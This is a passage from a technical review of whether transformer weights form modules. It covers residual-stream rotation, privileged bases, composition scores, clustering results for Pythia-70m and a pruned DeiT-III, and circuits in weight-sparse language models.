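Each neuron is exactly as active as before, and it writes a rotated version of its old output. If the embeddings, the attention blocks and the final output matrix undergo the same rotation, the model's predictions do not change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that these parts must share one rotation because they all use the same stream. That still leaves a lot of freedom, since a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters.

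In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices of a model with 200 million parameters. The loss rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

A small example shows what rotation does to the graph. Take a stream with two coordinates and a layer with two neurons, where each neuron reads one coordinate with weight 1. Its input matrix *W*, with one row per neuron, is the identity matrix. After a rotation of 45 degrees, it becomes

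$$WR^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}R^{\top}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One group contains the first coordinate and the first neuron, and the other contains the second coordinate and the second neuron. Before the rotation, no edge crosses between the groups, so C is 1 and the n-cut is 0. Afterwards, all four edges have the same absolute weight, 1/√2, and two of them cross. Half of the squared weight lies inside the groups, so C is 0.5, the chance level for two clusters. Each group has volume 4/√2, of which 2/√2 comes from edges that cross to the other group, so the n-cut is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No other split into two groups does better. The rotation takes the layer from perfectly modular to not modular at all, although its neurons respond to every input exactly as before. For an intermediate rotation angle θ, C is cos²θ.

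Neuron activities can't be freely rotated in this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the activities (1, −1) into (1, 0), a vector of length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, with length √2. Rotating before ReLU therefore gives a different result from rotating after it, and changing the surrounding linear layers can't undo this in general. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training makes special. Feed-forward neurons and the hidden neurons of a perceptron both have one by design.

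Normalization somewhat limits the freedom to rotate the residual stream. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so it commutes with rotation. But most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which singles out the stored axes. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, avoids this by first absorbing the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices.

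LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and an arbitrary rotation would move that direction. Rewriting the model again solves the problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) expresses LayerNorm as an RMSNorm preceded by a matrix that subtracts the mean, and the neighbouring linear layers can absorb that matrix. So any model that normalizes the stream before each block can be rewritten so that its stream can be rotated freely. Absorbing the scales also changes the weights by a different factor for each coordinate, so C may depend on whether a researcher has absorbed them, even without any rotation.

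Virtual weights do not have this problem, because rotating the residual stream leaves them unchanged. If neuron *i* writes *Rvᵢ* and neuron *j* reads with *Rkⱼ*, the dot product of these vectors is still *kⱼ · vᵢ*. In the two-neuron example, if two earlier neurons each write to a different coordinate with weight 1, their virtual weights to the two later neurons form the identity matrix before and after the rotation.

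The remedies for density and arbitrary axes therefore conflict. Removing the coordinates from the graph and using virtual weights avoids the choice of axes, but it adds hundreds of millions of edges, many of which may be interference. A small graph limited to actual weights has to keep the coordinates, so it also keeps the arbitrary axes.

### Trained streams do have special coordinates

The rotation argument shows that the coordinates need not mean anything, but there is good evidence that training often gives at least some of them a meaning. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that took extreme values on some inputs. If the axes were random, large features should be spread over many coordinates.

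They also used a more general test based on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the entries of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, it dropped to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It reached the same loss as an ordinary model, but the extreme values now appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their computations, and the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3. In another model, giving every read and write its own rotation almost eliminated the extreme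 values, again without raising the loss. So transformers don't need special coordinates to work well, and something in training creates them.

The researchers mainly suspected Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's past gradients, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a rotated copy of a model would learn the same way as the original. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with each optimizer. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

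Adam is probably not the only cause of the extreme coordinates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found them with every kind of normalization it tested. Removing normalization altogether and stabilizing training by other means made the extremes far smaller, even with Adam, and models of up to 1.2 billion parameters performed as well as before. Replacing Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that does not handle each coordinate separately, also reduced the extremes.

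In the largest test, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They used the Muon optimizer, a normalization step with a single scale and an additional learned projection of the embeddings. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Because they changed three things at once, the result does not isolate the optimizer's effect, but it shows that a fairly large model can work without special coordinates.

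Other architectural changes do not have this effect. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, to test whether the extremes arise because the stream serves too many functions. The models developed the same kind of extreme coordinate in the new channel.

Chance determines which coordinates become extreme. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The top three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default run, the same three coordinates remained on top from about step 4,000 until training ended at step 143,000. This randomness is not an objection to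 clustering, because relabelling the nodes of a graph does not change its n-cut. A run only has to settle on some set of axes.

A better objection is that the extreme coordinates are few and carry little information about the text. McClendon and colleagues describe the largest ones as concentrated at a single token position and nearly constant across inputs. Such a coordinate works more like a fixed bias than a signal between modules. In the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 coordinates had extreme values, less than 5 percent of the total, and the kurtosis results provide little evidence of how the rest align with the axes. Those results also describe activity, while a weight graph contains only weights.

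A graph with stream coordinates as nodes has some meaning for a model trained with Adam, but a high C could partly reflect the optimizer. A simple control is to rotate the stream at random and recompute C. If C fell, the clusters would depend on the stored axes. In that case, a model trained with Muon might have a lower C than one trained with Adam without being any less functionally modular.

### Connections that change with the text

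Even a perfect choice of axes would leave out part of the wiring, because some connections in a transformer depend on the input. The virtual weight *kⱼ · vᵢ* describes a direct path between two neurons at the same token position. Neurons at different positions can interact only through attention. Suppose a head at position *t* gives weight *Aₜₛ* to an earlier position *s*. Call its value matrix *W_V* and its output matrix *W_O*. The effective weight from neuron *i* at position *s* to neuron *j* at position *t* is then

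$$A_{ts}\;k_j^{\top}W_OW_V\,v_i$$

Everything after *Aₜₛ* is fixed once training ends, but *Aₜₛ* varies from 0 to 1 depending on the text, so the same two neurons may have a strong connection in one sentence and none in the next. Because *Aₜₛ* depends jointly on the stream at both positions, an ordinary edge, which joins two nodes, cannot represent it.

Normalization changes the effective weights too, because it scales all the virtual weights into a block by the same factor. This factor can be large. If 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the root mean square is about 36, and every ordinary signal at that position becomes 36 times weaker. McClendon and colleagues report coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one, usually at the first token.

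The influence of a perceptron's weights also depends on the input, because a ReLU neuron that stays at zero passes nothing on. Filan and colleagues ignored this in their graphs too. But the input changes only how active a perceptron's neurons are, while in a transformer it also changes which positions are connected and how strongly.

Researchers can deal with this by using data. Elhage and colleagues sometimes record the attention patterns for a text and hold them fixed while they change other parts of the model. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) instead compute each layer's Jacobian for 1,000 passages of text. This matrix describes how a small change in the stream before the layer affects the stream after it. Averaging such matrices would give a graph with fixed edges, but the edges would depend on the choice of texts, so the graph's modularity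 would no longer be purely structural.

### Whether components use separate parts of the stream

Components can all use the residual stream without interacting through it. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can store information in different subspaces (sets of directions), and that attention heads could write to entirely separate ones because each head uses so few dimensions. If groups of components used separate subspaces, the virtual weights between the groups would be near zero and the graph would split neatly into those groups.

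The residual stream has too few dimensions for every attention head and feed-forward layer to have its own subspace. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 144 heads has 64, so only 12 heads could write to the stream without overlap. The 3,072 neurons of a single feed-forward layer could fill all 768 dimensions by themselves. Partial separation is still possible, and researchers have looked for it in several ways.

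For attention heads, the usual tool is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced. It measures how much a later matrix *W₂* reads of what an earlier matrix *W₁* writes:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F}$$

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A rotation of the stream cancels out in the product, so the score does not depend on the choice of axes. For two randomly oriented matrices in a stream of 768 coordinates, the score is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036.

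In a small model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks, Elhage and colleagues found that most pairs of heads scored lower than random matrices would. Only one head in the first layer had a clear connection to heads in the second. They later corrected a software error in their diagram of these scores. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that some heads several layers apart communicate through subspaces of only one or two dimensions. It found these narrow channels where one head affects a later head's queries or values, but not where it affects the later head's keys.

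*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads that attend to the previous token and found that they mostly write to different subspaces, with little redundancy in what they read. This is fairly good evidence for separate channels between some heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends the idea to neurons and compares the residual stream to a radio band in which each component has its own frequencies.

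Lack of room cannot be the only reason that whole layers overlap in the residual stream. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimated how many of a model's 768 dimensions the stream uses at each depth. Among layers 8 to 11, the most any single layer used was about 175, and all four together used 183. Four separate subspaces of about that size would need around 600 or more, so the layers evidently share one working space. About 580 dimensions are left over, which is enough room for the layers to be further apart.

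Results on how well neighbouring layers match are mixed. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions in which one layer's Jacobian has its strongest output with the 64 directions to which the next layer's Jacobian responds most. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, the overlap was at or near the chance level of about 0.016. It was also low in OLMo before training, so the models did not learn to keep these directions apart. But *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that in a small transformer that had learned arithmetic with remainders, attention writes to almost the same directions that the feed-forward block reads from, with an average cosine of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). The feed-forward block's own input and output directions had an average cosine of 0.33, close to what random subspaces of that size would give. A general language model can hardly route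 everything through one channel, as a model with a single task can.

The model may also use some directions for intermediate work and others for output. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) measured the angle between what each block writes and the directions from which the model reads its final prediction. In a 12-layer model, attention blocks stayed at about 83 degrees throughout. Feed-forward blocks stayed near 85 degrees at first, then turned towards the output over the last four layers, reaching about 55 degrees. The early angles are weak evidence of deliberate separation, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the late turn is a real change. This turn separates early layers from late ones but does not divide neurons in the same layer into groups.

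This reply to the density argument therefore helps only a little with a partition of neurons. Narrow channels between heads suggest that a graph of heads could be sparse, but no comparable evidence shows that feed-forward neurons divide into groups that use separate parts of the stream.

### Why ResNets are a poor guide

The rotation argument does not apply to ResNets, so the low n-cuts of the three ResNets do not prove that a transformer can be clustered despite its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that ResNets apply a nonlinear function either to the stream itself or whenever a block reads from it. Since the function acts on each channel separately, a rotation would change what the network computes, just as it does for feed-forward neurons. The channels of a ResNet are therefore meaningful nodes, which the coordinates of a transformer's stream need not be.

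The density argument applies to them at least in part, because a block's output can remain in the running sum for several later blocks. But the graphs that Filan and colleagues clustered probably left out that sum, so the low n-cuts are not evidence against the argument.

### Four possible graphs

A researcher clustering a transformer has to choose which difficulties to accept. The simplest graph uses a single weight matrix, with the stream coordinates on one side and the neurons of one layer on the other. For a given token, normalization multiplies all the edges by the same factor, which changes neither C nor the n-cut, so the graph's dependence on the input doesn't matter. The only remaining difficulty is that the stream's axes are arbitrary, but a graph of this kind cannot show a module that spans several layers.

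A graph of one feed-forward block also includes the neurons' output weights. Each coordinate therefore appears twice, once where the block reads it and once where the block writes to it, and the two copies can fall into different groups. Of the four graphs, only the virtual weight graph can show groups of neurons across layers without depending on the axes, although it has all the other problems.

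A graph whose nodes are whole components is much smaller. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, with 11,298 possible connections from earlier to later ones. The five models that Li and Subramani studied, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. Composition scores can serve as edges, and subtracting the score of random matrices removes some of the accidental overlap. But each feed-forward block, with its thousands of neurons, becomes a single node, so the graph cannot show any groups inside it.

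Researchers can also avoid the stream and group the neurons in one layer by how often they are active together. This grouping does not depend on the stream's axes, but it does not test whether the weights are modular. The table compares the four weight graphs.

| Graph | Nodes | Density | Interference | Arbitrary axes | Dependence on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | stream coordinates, neurons of one layer | avoided | avoided | remains | avoided |
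| One feed-forward block | input coordinates, neurons, output coordinates | avoided | avoided | remains | mostly avoided |
| Virtual weights | feed-forward neurons of all layers | remains | remains | avoided | remains |
| Whole components | attention heads, feed-forward blocks | remains, but with few nodes | partly avoided | avoided | remains |

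## Clustering the weights of trained transformers

Very few researchers have clustered the weights of a trained transformer, and the two main results differ. Golechha and colleagues found that the weights of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, split into groups hardly better than chance. Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that a vision transformer was more clusterable than shuffled copies of itself, and that pruning widened the gap. The two studies used different graphs, measures and baselines, so both results can be right.

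### Clustering a matrix from both sides

Golechha and colleagues cluster one weight matrix at a time, treating each as a graph with two kinds of node, such as stream coordinates and neurons. Their algorithm adapts the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to these bipartite graphs.

1. Put the sizes of the weights in a matrix A. Divide each entry by the square root of its row's sum and by the square root of its column's sum, so that rows and columns with a lot of weight don't dominate.
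2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result and keep the *k* largest singular values. Each comes with two vectors, one with an entry for every row and one with an entry for every column.
3. Give each row *k* coordinates, namely its entries in the *k* row vectors, and sort the rows into *k* clusters with k-means. Then do the same for the columns.

In the first matrix of the six-neuron network, for example, the weights have sizes 4 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 4 in the second. Every row and column sums to 5, so the rescaled entries are 0.8 and 0.2. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.6. The first pair of singular vectors is constant, but in the second pair a1 and h1 have one sign and a2 and h2 have the other, so k-means separates a1 from a2 and h1 from h2.

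The algorithm has not yet established that a1 belongs with h1. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, but the within-cluster share C counts a weight as internal only if its row and column have the same cluster number. C is 32/34, or 0.94, if the numbers match, but 2/34, or 0.06, if k-means numbers the same column clusters the other way round. The algorithm that Golechha and colleagues published clusters rows and columns separately and has no step that matches the numbers.

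### Pythia-70m scores close to chance

Golechha and colleagues report these scores for Pythia-70m before any further training:

| Clusters *k* | Chance level 1/*k* | C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | +0.101 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | −0.010 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | +0.011 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | −0.005 |

They do not state which of the model's matrices the scores cover. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, with a C of about 0.6 for two clusters and lower values for more. Clustering by how similarly the weights' gradients behaved during training, instead of by the weights' sizes, helped the image classifier only a little. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces highly enmeshed clusters. (Fine-tuning with a clusterability penalty later raised every score for Pythia above 0.94.)

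Three of the five differences are negative, meaning that C is below 1/*k*. This shows that the row and column clusters were not matched in the best way, so the table understates how clusterable the weights are. For any clustering of the rows and columns, shifting the column clusters' numbers by one place, then by two, and so on, gives *k* different numberings. Each weight counts as internal in exactly one of them, so the *k* values of C add up to 1 and average 1/*k*. If one numbering scores below 1/*k*, another numbering of the same clusters must score above 1/*k*.

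The understatement is probably small. If a matrix had strong blocks, C would vary widely with the arbitrary numbering of the clusters. With four perfect blocks of equal size, it could be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many cluster numbers happened to match. The actual scores for four or more clusters are all within about 0.011 of 1/*k*. Even if each score averages several matrices, such close agreement at four values of *k* would be very unlikely in a strongly modular model. Weak modules, however, could easily have gone unnoticed.

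The score for two clusters, which looks like better evidence of structure, may only reflect unequal cluster sizes. Spectral clustering does not guarantee clusters of equal size, and if both the rows and the columns split 72 to 28, C would be about 0.60 by chance. Golechha and colleagues do not report the cluster sizes.

The chance level also doesn't account for the algorithm having chosen the clusters from the weights. Any search for clusters will pick up some accidental unevenness, as it did in untrained perceptrons. Golechha and colleagues did not use a shuffle baseline, which would correct for both unequal sizes and the search because the same algorithm would run on the shuffled matrices.

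A perfect score on one matrix would not show that a transformer has modules. Suppose a feed-forward block has four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 read only from one set of coordinates, and neurons 3 and 4 only from another. Neurons 1 and 3 write only to one set, and neurons 2 and 4 only to another. The input and output matrices each split perfectly, with a C of 1, but both input sets influence both output sets, so the block as a whole has no modules. Golechha and colleagues make the related point that a module spanning several layers requires the clusters on the output side of one matrix to match those on the input side of the next.

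A low score is also inconclusive, because rotating the residual stream can hide a perfect split into modules without changing what the model computes. The Pythia scores are therefore reasonable evidence against strong modules along the stored axes of single matrices, but weak evidence about other kinds of modularity.

### A vision transformer beats its shuffled copies

Zhang's study comes much closer to the original tests on image networks. It uses DeiT-III, a vision transformer that processes 16 × 16 pixel patches of an image as tokens. Like GPT-2 small, DeiT-III has 12 layers, a residual stream with 768 coordinates and 3,072 neurons per feed-forward block.

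Zhang made a separate graph for each feed-forward block. The nodes are the coordinates the block reads, its neurons and the coordinates it writes. Including both matrices rules out the crossed grouping described above, because a neuron has to be in the same group for reading and writing. Zhang then used spectral clustering to split each graph into 12 groups and compared the n-cut with those of 20 shuffled copies. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of the copies minus the n-cut of the real block, so a larger gap means more modular weights.

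The unpruned model had an average gap of 0.27. All 12 blocks had positive gaps, ranging from 0.45 in each of the first three blocks to 0.10 in the ninth. The n-cuts of the shuffled copies had a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so even the smallest gap is far larger than chance would produce. But the effect is small, since a gap of 0.27 across 12 clusters means that a random step is only about 2 percentage points less likely to leave its cluster than in a shuffled copy. Filan and colleagues also found a reliable but small effect in perceptrons, whose gap on MNIST, also with 12 clusters, was 0.15 before pruning and 0.30 after it.

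Zhang then pruned the model, mainly with Wanda. For each output of a matrix, Wanda removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input activity. Zhang trained each pruned model for two more passes through the data to recover accuracy. An unpruned copy, the finetuned dense control, received the same extra training to separate the effects of pruning from those of further training.

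The table shows the results for models that recovered by training on the image labels. The last column gives results for shuffled copies that keep the removed weights at zero. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* uses the same control.

| DeiT-III model | Accuracy (%) | Gap, all entries shuffled | Gap, only remaining weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 0.27 | same |
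| Finetuned dense control | 81.6 | 0.27 | same |
| 10% pruned | 81.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 30% pruned | 81.7 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 50% pruned | 81.6 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 70% pruned | 80.4 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 80% pruned | 76.9 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5 | 1.03 | 0.48 |

Further training without pruning left the gap at 0.27, so pruning caused the increase. At 70 percent pruning, the gap doubled and accuracy was about one point lower than the control's. The gap of 1.03 at 90 percent is less impressive because the model had lost 20 points of accuracy.

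Most of the increase comes from which weights remain, not how large they are. Between 10 and 70 percent pruning, the gap in the last column hardly changes, while the gap against full shuffles doubles. Some of this may reflect how Wanda works. Every neuron in a layer receives the same inputs, so Wanda tends to keep the weights from the most active inputs for all of them. The resulting pattern depends partly on the activity that images produce in the model. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and ignores activity, gives some support to this explanation. At 70 percent pruning, it produced a gap of 0.48 against full shuffles and 0.39 against copies that keep the pattern, so the pattern accounted for less than half of the increase.

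Pruning also produced many tiny clusters. Those with less than 1 percent of a block's nodes made up 20 percent of the clusters in the original model and about 40 percent, or roughly five of the twelve, in the pruned ones. Together they never contained more than 1.5 percent of the nodes. As in some perceptrons trained with an L2 penalty, a few tiny clusters could account for part of the low n-cut while nearly all the neurons stay as entangled as before.

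Zhang did not rotate the stream and recompute the gap, so some of the modularity may also depend on the stored axes.

### Why the two results differ

The results for Pythia and DeiT-III do not conflict. DeiT-III's effect is about 2 percentage points, and an effect that small would hardly have shown up in the Pythia table, even allowing for the difference between C and the n-cut. The Pythia scores for four or more clusters deviate from 1/*k* by up to 1 percentage point in either direction, and the cluster numbers may not match.

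The graphs also differ, since Zhang clusters whole feed-forward blocks, while Golechha and colleagues cluster single matrices, in which only half of a neuron's connections can influence its cluster. C squares the weights, so it depends more on the largest ones. Zhang used 12 clusters, while Golechha and colleagues used between 2 and 8. In perceptrons, the effect disappeared with 2 clusters.

The difference in baseline probably matters most. Zhang compared real weights with the same weights in random order, while Golechha and colleagues compared them with a formula for equal clusters. A network can be more modular than its shuffled copies and still be close to 1/*k*, as the perceptrons were. An absolute measure is the right one for Golechha and colleagues' question, which was whether anyone could study the clusters in isolation. DeiT-III also does badly by that measure, since most of a typical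 group's edge weight leaves the group.

Language models may really be less clusterable than vision transformers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the n-cut of a large language model with that of its shuffled copies. Zhang's review of earlier work that used this kind of test mentions only perceptrons and convolutional networks. Existing computing power is enough for the comparison, at least for small models. A feed-forward block of Pythia-70m has 2,048 neurons and reads from and writes to a stream with 512 coordinates, so its graph would have 3,072 nodes and about 2.1 million edges, less than half as many as a block of DeiT-III.

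### More modular weights without simpler circuits

Zhang also tested whether the pruned models make their decisions in a simpler way. For this, Zhang searched for the circuit behind a model's decision about one class, such as whether an image shows an American alligator. The circuit's nodes are chosen from 74,160 candidates, which are the attention heads' queries, keys and values, the feed-forward neurons, and the entries of the vectors that each block reads and writes. The search learned which nodes to keep, with a penalty for each node kept, and replaced the activity of every other node with its average.

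A circuit that reproduces its model less accurately can be smaller, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. For each of 100 classes, Zhang cut every model's circuit down to the smallest size that still agreed with its own model to the same degree, corrected for chance agreement. Zhang also limited how much normalization could amplify the stream. Removing nodes shrinks the stream, and normalization then amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Without the limit, circuits from pruned models could look smaller than they were.

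With these precautions, the original model's circuits contained 15.0 percent of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. The pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison with the finetuned dense control, further training alone added 0.24 points, and 70 percent pruning added another 0.58. The circuits did not become more separate either. Nodes common to nearly all classes made up a share of the typical circuit that changed little at 70 percent pruning and rose by about a tenth at 90 percent.

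The evidence that the circuits did not get smaller is stronger than the evidence that they got larger. Pruned models are more easily damaged when nodes are replaced, so they may need larger circuits just to keep working during the procedure. When Zhang replaced a random 10 percent of nodes with their averages, the original model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the models with 70 percent pruning kept about half, and those with 90 percent pruning kept almost none. When Zhang instead replaced removed nodes with their activity on other images, the circuits were still larger at 70 percent pruning, but there was no clear difference at 90 percent.

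The circuits do seem to contain weights that matter to the classes. Zhang pruned the model by 70 percent without retraining it, then restored only the removed weights that lay inside one class's original circuit. With Wanda, this reversed 93 percent of the damage to the classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 percent. The negative result is therefore hard to attribute to a failure to find the right circuits.

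The control was essential for interpreting other measures. The neurons most important for a class became worse at distinguishing it after pruning and retraining, as their score fell from 0.853 to 0.791. The score fell further in the unpruned control, to 0.773, so the drop is not evidence that pruning caused damage.

### Language models trained with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformer language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the permitted share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

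They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss, with all other nodes held at their average activity. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a single stream coordinate that a block reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same training loss.

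These circuits are small enough to understand completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. An attention channel responds to opening brackets, and its head averages that response over the text so far and writes the average to residual stream coordinate 1249. A later head checks whether the value is high enough to require two closing brackets. Because the circuit relies on an average, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar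 ability.

Sparse training also ties the residual stream to particular axes, because a rotation would turn a matrix with few nonzero weights into one with many. This makes coordinate 1249 a meaningful node, which a coordinate of an ordinary model need not be. Sparse language models would therefore be good candidates for clustering, but Gao and colleagues did not cluster their weights.

Small circuits are not necessarily modules, either. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 such edges. A partition of the whole weight graph would have to cut many of these connections, even though each circuit is easy to describe. Sparse training also requires 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of comparable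 ability.

### What could reconcile the circuit results

Part of the difference between the sparse language models and the pruned vision transformers comes from counting edges instead of nodes. If 10 coordinates connect to 10 neurons, a dense matrix has 100 edges between them, while a matrix with one weight in ten remaining has about 10 edges but the same number of nodes. At 70 and 90 percent pruning, Zhang's circuits also had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original circuits, but removing weights throughout the model would produce a reduction close to this. The pruned circuits made up a slightly larger share of the remaining weights than the original circuits did of all the weights.

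Some of the difference remains, however, when circuits are measured in nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, this time with simple English stories, and counted the nodes in each circuit. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

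Drori also found reasons to distrust the circuit extraction method. Pruning could find a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, while the real task of choosing the right pronoun needed about 10. Some nodes had different roles in the pruned and the full model. Circuits also became much larger when Drori fixed the normalization scale to its value in the full model, which is the problem that Zhang's limit addresses. It is still unclear whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a stricter method, but the successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least some of their circuits are genuine.

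A second possible explanation is the point at which the model becomes sparse. Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised in another way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide some support in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set single feed-forward weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the rule also worked on new text.

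In the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, but those two models also differ in training data and other ways. Drori's sparse and dense models are a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and their figures were 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted only nonzero weights, so the sparse models' higher percentages are not simply a result of having more zeros.

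Training from scratch may not be necessary, though. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary trained models and approximates a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. This creates new intermediate units, each of which reads from and writes to only a few places. In GPT-2 small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than transcoder circuits to preserve the model's predictions equally well.

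Exact factorizations into dense matrices needed more edges, so new units were not enough without sparse connections. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small and tuned the remaining values, which gave a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, the factorized model's circuits remained effective, but removing the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or improved it.

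This comparison suggests that the choice of units matters as well as the timing. Pruning keeps the original neurons and coordinates, while factorization introduces new units that may fit the computation better. But the comparison is not a full test of sparse training, because about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, far more than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

The degree of sparsity and the tasks differ too. Zhang's most heavily pruned model kept one weight in ten, compared with one in a thousand in the sparsely trained language model. Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark takes a few steps, whereas distinguishing an alligator from 999 other classes uses much of what a vision model can do. A decision that needs 15 percent of all nodes may have no small circuit. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, which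 would show whether the timing of sparsity matters with the architecture and task held constant.

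## Graphs built from activity, heads and features

A weight graph of a transformer either includes residual stream coordinates, whose axes are partly arbitrary, or links neurons directly, which takes hundreds of millions of edges. Several researchers have tried to avoid both problems by changing the nodes or the edges. Some link units that are active together, some cluster attention heads, and some look for new units that interact less than neurons do.

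### Correlations between stream coordinates

Fernando and Guitchounts kept the stream coordinates as nodes but linked them by how they vary together. They ran their 1,000 passages through the Llama, OLMo and Gemma models and recorded the stream at the last token of each passage, before every attention block and every feed-forward block. At each point, they correlated every pair of coordinates across the passages and kept each coordinate's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, as links. The Leiden algorithm found between 6 and 87 communities per layer in every model, and the communities changed gradually with depth.

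At least part of this structure exists before training. Fernando and Guitchounts also found communities in OLMo with its random starting weights. To test whether these communities mattered to the computation, they reduced each layer's Jacobian to a coarse version that describes only how whole communities affect one another, and measured how much of the Jacobian's variance it kept. In all 32 layers of the untrained model, the coarse version kept more variance when it was based on the communities than when it was based on random groups of the same sizes. The median z-score was 19.2, higher than in any trained model.

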